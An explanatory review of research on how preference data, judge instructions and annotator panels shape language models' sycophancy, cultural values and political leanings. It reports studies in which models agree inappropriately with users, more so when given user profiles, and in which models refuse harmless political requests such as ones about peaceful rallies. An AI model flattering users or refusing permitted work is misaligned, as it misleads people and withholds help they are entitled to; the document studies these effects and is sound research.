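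Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak, which is a fair description of the labels. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena. Training could still exaggerate this mild preference, as in the earlier example of jokes, but they didn't train a model on these labels to see by how much.

In a controlled training experiment, researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one emphasising it and one favouring its opposite. The researchers then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the same 30,823 prompts, changing only the judge's instructions.

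Some of the instructions went further than the name of the value implies. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite instructions and 37.9% for neutral ones. The effect is small, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points after 10 steps and went in the same direction for all 20 values, reaching 6 points for supportiveness. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect was positive for some and negative for others.

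This experiment meets most of the conditions for a causal test, and it varied a page of instructions to a machine. COIG-P's judges also worked from written instructions, so the people who wrote them may have influenced a model's manner more directly than the Tieba users whose questions it answered.

The tendency to agree also depends on the information a model has about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph user profile before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models, more than twice the effect of the judges' instructions. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Anyone comparing a forum-trained model with an exam-trained one would have to give both the same information about the user, because a difference in that information could easily hide the effect of the training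 data.

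## Which cultures do the resulting models resemble?

Researchers compare a model with a country by giving the model questions from an opinion survey and checking how closely its answers match those of the country's respondents. They most often use the World Values Survey, which repeats questions about religion, family, work and politics in dozens of countries every few years.

A country's answers to a question form a set of percentages, and so do a model's, because a model gives each possible answer some probability. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, scored how similar two such sets are with the formula

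similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and averaged the scores over all questions. N is the number of possible answers, listed in their natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, where work means the share of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. If everyone in a country gives the first of four answers and the model always gives the last, W is 3 and the similarity is 0.

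Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model made by Anthropic whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Treating this as a choice between two answers, N − 1 is 1 and W is simply the gap:

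model and Americans: 1 − (0.412 − 0.0135) ≈ 0.60

model and Russians: 1 − (0.831 − 0.0135) ≈ 0.18

Americans are the closer match. But the same formula gives 0.58 for Americans and Russians, so on this question Americans are about as far from the model as they are from Russians. The country a model resembles most may still not resemble it very much. (Durmus and colleagues used a different measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. It ranks the two countries the same way here.)

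### The first three studies

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The answers of models with only pretraining were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and richer people.

The tuned models also became less similar to every group. For people earning under $30,000, similarity was 0.801 with the older davinci model and 0.692 with the tuned text-davinci-003. For people earning $100,000 or more, it was 0.777 and 0.708. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people within each group disagree.

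Durmus and colleagues used 2,556 questions to extend the method to countries. Their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked for the stage of training at which this lean appears. They compared the same models before and after alignment on 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before alignment, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, but after alignment, as Llama 2 Chat, they agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to Chinese respondents, but it hardly changed relative to Germans and Australians.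 The other models showed similar trends.

### Do Chinese models answer like Chinese people?

None of these three studies tested a model from a Chinese company, so the lean might have reflected where the models were made. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, Claude and GPT. One had 36 statements about values such as care, loyalty and authority, and the other had 19 World Values Survey items on whether actions such as divorce can be justified.

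Haslett and colleagues compared the models with 1,032 Chinese and American people on the first questionnaire and 5,165 on the second. They adjusted for some respondents giving higher ratings to everything, then measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1.

Every model that could be scored was closer to the American participants than to the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Compared with the Chinese participants, the models and the Americans were much more accepting of casual sex and homosexuality, somewhat more accepting of divorce and abortion, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On average, Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. None of the 19 items covers what children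 owe their parents, and the result might have been different on that subject.

Results from other questionnaires are more mixed. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) uses psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey, which scores countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 all closely matched the United States, and neither prompts in Chinese nor an instruction to answer as a Chinese person brought them close to China. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* also places DeepSeek near the American models on some of Hofstede's dimensions, but finds Qwen close to Chinese values on all of them.

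These results don't necessarily conflict, because Qwen's answers can be as accepting of hierarchy as Chinese people's and still be closer to Americans' on casual sex. The results are a reason to avoid saying that a model has "Chinese values" or "American values" in general.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) covers the newest models in these comparisons: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study uses ten World Values Survey indicators to place 40 countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (a focus on economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, equality and participation). The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

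When Daryani and colleagues asked about "a population of adults" without naming a country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' true positions. Always guessing the centre of the map would have been more accurate. When the question named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models evidently encode a lot of information about how countries differ, but their default answers don't resemble those of a typical country.

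Even with the country named, Qwen, a Chinese model, placed countries 0.12 units too far towards self-expression values, which researchers usually associate with the West. The lean was smaller in GPT (0.09) and Claude (0.04), and Gemini showed none. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

### Where Chinese and American models differ

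The two groups of models differ more on politics, especially when China is involved. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without asking for an opinion. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed.

Buyl and colleagues found that American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the maker differ in this comparison, but the differences between regions remained after averaging over languages. Chinese models designed mainly for users in China also differed from those designed for international users.

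Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after the training that follows pretraining. In their scenarios, two countries are in a dispute, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and the model has to say which acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and also asked which acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first answer wouldn't look like a preference. The scores are log-odds of siding with China, where 0 means no preference:

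| Model | Company | Pretraining only | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's final score means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. No other Chinese model scored nearly as high, and Yi moved slightly against China. All three Western models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04.

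Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. Seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly one time in eight, so the general pattern is weaker evidence than Qwen's individual result. All the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Refusals differ too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changes only the country in political requests. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China much more often than requests about a foreign or fictional country. Refusal depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it was critical, and the models refused even some requests about peaceful pro-government rallies.

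On general political questions, models from different countries look much more alike. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models fell in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. A model can give liberal answers about abortion and still favor the position of its home country's government in a border dispute.

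### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Someone who asks a question in Arabic might expect an answer closer to the views of Arabic speakers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the models' English answers and those of the matching people was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much of that distance each change to the prompt removed:

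| Model | Language changed | User's country mentioned | Model asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction worked better, though it reduced the distance by only about a fifth for GPT-5.4. The improvement was largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smaller on democracy and trust in institutions.

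A model's predictions can also exaggerate a country's views. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, up from 0.8% when the question didn't mention a country. About 31% of Russians choose that answer, roughly the same share as Americans.

Language has larger effects on some political questions. Bladon and Bent found that answers from Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when the scenarios were in French, with the score rising from −1.46 in English to +0.45. Qwen's answers were less favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and its score fell from +2.91 to +1.92.

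Refusals can also depend on language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English, according to research cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. A survey of such models might record no opinion in one language and a clear one in another.

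### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

Opinion surveys assume that people have views and will give roughly the same answers if the options are reversed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models often answer inconsistently. They put 180 questions to five models, reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the typical spread between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

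The tone of the instructions can also change a model's position on the cultural map. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models the same ten questions with neutral, friendly and combative instructions. Mistral 7B moved by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, while one small Qwen model moved by only 0.1.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation from rerunning the question to the variation from rewording the instructions, then divided the total by the spread between models. The result was above 1, meaning more noise than difference between models, in 49 of 117 cases. This is a good reason not to use one set of answers to conclude that GPT-4o is more secular than Claude, but a weaker reason to doubt a tendency that all the models share. With neutral instructions, all ten models that Nguyen and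 Ahmad could place, including four Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half of the map.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that five models' positions on the Political Compass varied between English, Spanish and French, but all 15 positions were on the economic left and 14 were on the libertarian side.

Santurkar and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection by repeating their analysis with different prompt formats and option orders, and their results held. Daryani and colleagues asked each model for percentages across all the answers instead of a single choice, and averaged ten repetitions. They cite earlier tests on World Values Survey questions in which rewording barely changed such percentages, with correlations above 0.96. But a model asked what percentage of adults would agree is estimating other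 people's opinions. It may do that well and still give very different advice when a user asks what to do.

Multiple-choice questions can also create a preference. Khan and colleagues revisited a study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings disappeared when the options included indifference.

Models' free-text answers don't always match their forced choices, either. When Bladon and Bent let the finished models reason for a sentence or two first, six of the seven still leaned the same way on China, but Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Buyl and colleagues avoid this problem by never asking for an opinion, but they rely on each model to judge the tone of its own writing.

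A national average can also hide disagreement within a country. In the questionnaire on care, loyalty and authority, the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. Haslett and colleagues therefore checked whether the models leaned towards Americans more than the Chinese average did, and all 20 did, by a wide margin. Comparing the full distribution of answers also helps, because a model that always gives the most popular answer will then score badly in a divided country. But even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model represents a minority well when a member of that minority asks for advice.

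Five of the 20 models refused to answer some World Values Survey items every time, including whether abortion is justifiable. Haslett and colleagues left those models out of the main comparison on the items they refused, so the comparison lacks the most cautious models on the questions where cultures differ most.

### What causes the resemblance?

Models learn a lot about morality during pretraining, before alignment. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, after pretraining alone, seven models had internal patterns that separated kinds of moral language much as people do, and that later training adjusted these patterns selectively. About half the text on the web is in English, and Haslett and colleagues think this is a likely reason Chinese models lean American.

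*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searches the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for phrases that appear in its answers to moral questions. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But the pretraining data is so much larger than the post-training data that it would supply most matches even if post-training had determined the model's stance.

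Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2's answers were closer to Nigerians' views before alignment and closer to Americans' views afterward. The labellers' preferences are an obvious possible cause. The groups whose views were closest to the answers of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the labellers OpenAI had described for an earlier project, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65.

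Two results count against human labellers as the main cause. Three of the four finished models that Ryan and colleagues studied were trained on GPT-4's preferences instead of people's, and they too shifted towards Americans. GPT-4's own labellers may have influenced these models, but only indirectly. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback, most of it from North Americans, and saw no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

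The choice of prompts could also affect which cultures a model resembles. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) counts explicit references to culture in training data and finds that their share is largest in pretraining data, smaller in fine-tuning data, smaller still in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and smallest in reasoning data. That leaves few examples where preference labels could correct a cultural bias the model already has, although a dataset can also teach values without mentioning a culture.

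Developers' own principles may also contribute. Haslett and colleagues point out that companies train models to be harmless. In their data, the Americans rated statements about care higher than any other kind, while the Chinese participants rated them only about average. A Chinese company that trains its model to be harmless could therefore move it closer to the Americans' ratings without intending to.

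The best evidence about mixtures of opinion comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues' *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained models on datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%.

On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If a group supplied 70% of the answers, the model gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time. Answers to other questions shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting a model reason before answering brought its answers close to the proportions in its data. Liu and colleagues controlled the mix of groups in the training data, so they could establish that it caused the shift, at least for multiple-choice answers.

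They also trained three smaller models, two of them from other model families, to imitate the finished ones on ordinary tasks, using data with no explicit opinion questions. The smaller models still picked up their teachers' preferences. American values could therefore plausibly have reached Chinese models through answers written by American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, but nobody has shown that this explains DeepSeek's survey answers.

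The political differences probably have other causes. Qwen had almost no preference about China before its later training and a strong one afterwards, so pretraining text alone can't explain its lean, though Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a preference could have been present but hidden. Chinese law requires companies to build socialist values into their models, which fits both this result and the refusals. Forum votes seem unlikely to teach a model to refuse help with a pro-government rally, but a company worried about officials' reactions has a clear reason to train it to refuse.

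Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI all operate under Chinese law, but their models turned out quite different. Company choices must matter as well, though Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible or whether any company intended the result. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also finds differences that don't follow national lines. Instruction tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to put a person's own preferences ahead of social norms, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms.

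Pretraining is a stronger candidate for explaining the effect of language. Before any later training, all seven of Bladon and Bent's models favoured China a little more in Chinese than in English. On average, the finished models didn't show a clearly larger effect, although Mistral did.

None of these studies trained a model on forum votes or exam answer keys, so they can't show how much either source contributes to the models' cultural leanings. Ryan and colleagues come closest for forums. They tested Starling, whose reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings, with 554 questions from r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model placed the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its ranking correlated at 0.93 with American public opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll.

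The language model trained with those rewards didn't reproduce this ranking. Its ranking stayed close to the starting model's, probably because questions about countries rarely came up during training. For the same reason, votes from cooking forums might not change how a model rates other countries.

The evidence that exam questions influenced the models is just as uncertain. Training on a civil service question about national security would push a model in the direction Qwen leans, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether it used such questions. Whatever Chinese forum and exam material the ten Chinese companies' models learned from, their answers about either divorce or homosexuality were not close to those of the Chinese public.

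One possible reason is that American models wrote some of the answers in COIG-P. A model trained on those answers might reproduce the American models' values in fluent Chinese, even when the training question came from a Baidu Tieba user.

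## Can other sources or reweighting represent more people?

If a dataset contains too little from some group, a developer can count that group's contributions more heavily. Survey researchers have long corrected their samples this way, with the formula

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

If women write 20% of a forum's posts and a developer wants women and men to count equally, each post by a woman gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each post by a man gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. One post by a woman then counts as much as four by men. In a dataset of 10,000 posts, the 2,000 by women and the 8,000 by men each have a total weight of 5,000.

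The weighted data is less informative than it looks, because half of the result depends on only 2,000 posts. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted posts would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (2,000 × 2.5² + 8,000 × 0.625²) = 6,400

Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, describe software from Meta that calculates such weights and reports how much they inflate the variance.

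Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting on simulated judgements of 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated population was quick to call a tweet offensive and half was slow to. They trained one model on six judgements from each group per tweet, and another on six from the slow group and three from the quick group. A third model used the same unbalanced data with the three quick-group judgements duplicated, which has the same effect as doubling their weight.

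With the copies added, the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive came about as close to the true share of people who thought so as it did with balanced data. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly differed between the models, since changing the proportions often leaves the majority the same. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying didn't help overall, though it seemed to help on the tweets people disagreed about most.

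### Where weights fail

Reweighting can't help a group that is missing altogether, because a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the data, which would be zero. A nearly absent group is almost as hard to represent. If a community makes up 1% of the population but wrote two of the 10,000 posts, each post gets a weight of 50, and those two posts represent the whole community.

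Weighting also relies on the people in the data resembling the rest of their group. Suppose that 60% of all women and 50% of all men hold some view, so 55% of the population does. Among people who post on the forum, 50% of men but only 40% of women hold it. If women write 20% of the posts, then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 50% = 48% of posts come from people with the view. Weighting women and men equally changes the figure to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%, which is further from the truth because it gives more influence to women whose views differ from those of women overall.

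Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only when the traits used for the weights are related to the judgements. Their simulation guaranteed this relationship because the two groups differed in no other way. With real annotators, a developer has to find out which traits matter, get honest answers about them, and find reliable figures for the whole population.

Developers can rarely reweight forum votes by voters' demographics. A developer might guess some writers' gender from their usernames, but can't give women's votes more weight without knowing who cast them. An outsider can do little more than choose different forums or give some forums more weight than others.

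Even with perfect weights, a single model is a compromise between groups. In the earlier example of two communities that disagreed about jokes, weighting them equally brings the joke's win rate to 50%. The trained model would no longer joke almost all the time, but if it joked in half of its answers before training, it would still do so with everyone afterward.

The developer also has to choose the target population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this the central challenge and argues that deciding what to estimate comes before fitting a richer model. Equal shares for men and women are easy to defend, but it is much harder to say whether a model sold in 100 countries should weight those countries by population, by number of users or equally.

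### PRISM: asking people directly

Recruiting people avoids some of these problems, since researchers can decide whom to invite and ask who they are. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. They aimed for census-matched samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States, and ran 33 separate studies for other countries so that those with the most Prolific members would not dominate.

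Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Each person chose whether to talk about anything, something connected with their values, or something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale, recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

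PRISM's model rankings depended on who took part. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Counting only people born in African countries moved one Mistral model up seven places, and counting only people born in Asia moved a Llama model down seven. GPT models ranked well below their positions on LMArena, perhaps because PRISM's conversations were more about values and less about code.

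The mix of participants also affected which topics came up. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to ask about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and participants from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But people from very different backgrounds often started conversations with nearly the same message, so most topics weren't specific to one group.

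Kirk and colleagues tested who gains from being consulted by having panels of Americans choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 tended to choose better-liked models than panels of 10. When all 100 were men, their choice was worse for everyone else than a representative panel's. An all-white panel's choice had at least as high an average rating across the whole American sample but left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

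No panel could choose a model that suited everyone. When the most popular model was among the options, it was Americans' first choice only 45% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. The panels chose between finished models, so the experiment doesn't measure what training on each panel's ratings would do. *PEBS* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, with a reward model trained on pooled ratings from 1,113 PRISM participants. When tested on 278 other participants, the model picked the answer they preferred 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

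PRISM's participants are still people who speak English and do paid tasks online, and they are disproportionately white and Western. Israelis made up 94% of its Middle Eastern group. The war between Israel and Hamas was a frequent topic, yet the sample had very few people from Muslim countries in the region.

### Community Alignment: changing the answers as well

Better recruitment doesn't help if all the answers annotators can choose from express the same values. If both replies to a grieving user are secular, giving religious annotators three times the weight still won't capture a preference for a religious reply.

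Zhang and colleagues at Meta measured how common this problem is. They used the polling firm YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw everyday requests such as "Help me talk to my mom" and chose between answers written to reflect different values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. The models' English answers mostly reflected secular, self-expressive values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

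People in the same country differed a lot on these everyday requests, and the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. So a dataset with the right number of Indians and Italians could still miss most of the disagreement.

The remedy, used in Zhang and colleagues' training experiment, is to have a single model write several answers meant to represent different values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes similar ones less likely in the same set. It raised the share of sets that included an answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share with one emphasising economic and physical security from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of value.

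Community Alignment, the dataset built this way, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. About two thirds aren't in English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree on a single question. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

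It also has gaps. Llama generated the candidates for the fixed prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, health and human rights, although annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts. Llama also generated all the answers, so values it can't express well may still be missing.

Recruitment was difficult even with Meta's budget. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The instructions were in English, so everyone had to know some English, which probably kept out many people with less schooling. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

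### What panels cost

At £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, PRISM's 1,500 participants would have earned roughly £15,750 in total, or about £2 per conversation, before any fees or researchers' time. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

| Dataset | Size | Judges | Judges' pay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 pairs | Unidentified Reddit voters | None | People who don't use Reddit or don't vote |
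| WorldPM | About 15 million pairs | Unidentified Stack Exchange voters | None | People who don't use Stack Exchange or don't vote |
| PRISM | 27,172 rated exchanges | 1,500 people with profiles | £9 an hour | People who don't speak English or do online tasks |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people with profiles | $28–90 an hour | All but five countries; people with little English or schooling |

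A panel can't match the forums for size. At the $1.63 per judgement that Ayad's team paid in 12 countries, replacing WorldPM's 15 million votes would cost about $24 million. But a developer doesn't need that many judgements on whether an explanation of algebra is clear. It would make more sense to spend the money on questions that divide people, where more votes from the same forum add little.

Panels, like forum datasets, select people in four steps. People have to join a site, accept the task, finish it and pass the quality checks. Meta removed more than 350 annotators who failed such checks. With a panel, however, researchers can record who dropped out at each step and invite more people like them.

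### Models that know which community they serve

A developer can tell the model whom it is answering instead of finding one compromise. ComPO did this with some success by giving the model the name of the Reddit forum.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a related method called jury learning. It models each annotator separately, and the developer then chooses which people or groups should decide and in what proportions. A developer could use a jury that is half women without collecting new labels if enough women labelled the original data. The method makes the choice of proportions visible but doesn't determine what they should be.

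It is difficult to check whether a community would accept the result. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit content to test how well models fit different communities. Three paid annotators, instructed to set their own views aside, judge which response in each pair better fits a written profile of the community. The community's members might describe themselves quite differently than the profile does.

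A community label can also hide disagreement within the community. Someone who asks in Hindi may want a secular answer, as many of the Indians in Meta's survey did. A model that assumes otherwise would still be imposing a default, just a different one. If users can state their own preferences, the model doesn't have to guess, and 12% of PRISM's participants asked for some kind of customisation even though no question mentioned it by name.

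### Recording who did what

Developers can correct only the gaps they know about. A provenance record for each prompt would name the source, the authors, the filters and the judge. The table compares the raspberry question from SHP with an invented question of the kind found in COIG-P:

| Field | Raspberry question | Invented question about a sick father |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AskCulinary on Reddit | Baidu Tieba |
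| Author of the question | An unidentified user | An unidentified user |
| Authors of the answers | Two unidentified users | Two named language models |
| Filters | Moderators; Stanford's rules on forum size, edits, timing and scores | Removal of near-duplicates; a minimum score from Qwen2-72B |
| Judge | Reddit voters, 340 to 166 | One named model, 8 to 6 |

With records like these, a developer could count how many pairs each judge supplied, give some sources more weight, or retrain a model without one filter and see what changes. Outsiders could do the same if the developer published the records. None of this is possible if the data is labeled only "human feedback" or "web data".

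Recording the judge's name may not be enough. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that managers or clients often decide which values annotators should apply. A useful record would therefore also include the annotators' instructions and say who wrote them.

Privacy limits how much detail a record can hold. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion and intimate relationships, and Kirk and colleagues warn that somebody might identify participants despite their pseudonyms. Forum users often don't know that their posts are training data, so researching their backgrounds to complete a record would invade their privacy more. Guessing their backgrounds is unreliable, as May's team found when it tried to infer Stack Overflow users' gender.

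### Are the labels preferences at all?

Reweighting and recruitment both depend on labels expressing what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) People in surveys often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

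One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Across PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which someone rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of them. They also examined 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly the same exchange, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. Most of the meaningless ratings were of greetings and other routine exchanges, which matter least for values.

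In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters made the results more lenient.

Some of the 18.6% may come simply from having fewer raters, since removing people at random would also overturn narrow majorities. Consistent ratings also don't prove that someone has a genuine view, because a person who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent. This could explain part of the 13-point gap. But the raters did respond to wording. When two requests meant the same thing, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and one person rated equivalent instructions for sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

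Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors won't average out in a large dataset, because they lean in one direction. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which remained among raters who passed attention checks. Because repeating questions is expensive, they suggest repeating only a few. They concede that nobody knows yet whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

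If a panel member answers carelessly, a weight of 2.5 makes that answer count two and a half times as much. Repeating some questions to check for consistency would be a sensible addition to any panel. Forum votes have the advantage that people with no opinion can scroll past. But the experiments with early votes suggest that many voters form an opinion partly from the score they see, and an outsider can't ask the same voter twice.

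### Do people want the same things?

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written about how an AI should behave, rather than using ratings. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought other people were suppressing. Two other subjects divided participants openly:

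| Subject | Participants who mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 229 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Safety guardrails | 162 | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this, but there are good objections to part of their argument. The answers averaged 40 words, so a participant who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Two people sorting the same answers into categories agreed only moderately, which makes small differences between the percentages unreliable. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that models still make things up because developers have failed to identify what people want, but a developer can know that users want the truth and still be unable to build a model that always tells it.

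Many of the wishes are also compatible. A model can cite experts and mention a serious objection in the same answer. Participants often attached conditions, such as wanting an AI to sound human only on request, and a reward model can learn conditions that appear in the prompt. Preferences about guardrails are harder to reconcile, because letting one user get dangerous instructions affects people who never use the model. Individual settings can't resolve that conflict, so somebody has to set a rule for everyone.

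### Whose preferences should count?

Coyne argues that developers consult people for three reasons, and that each calls for a different panel. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to more cases. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

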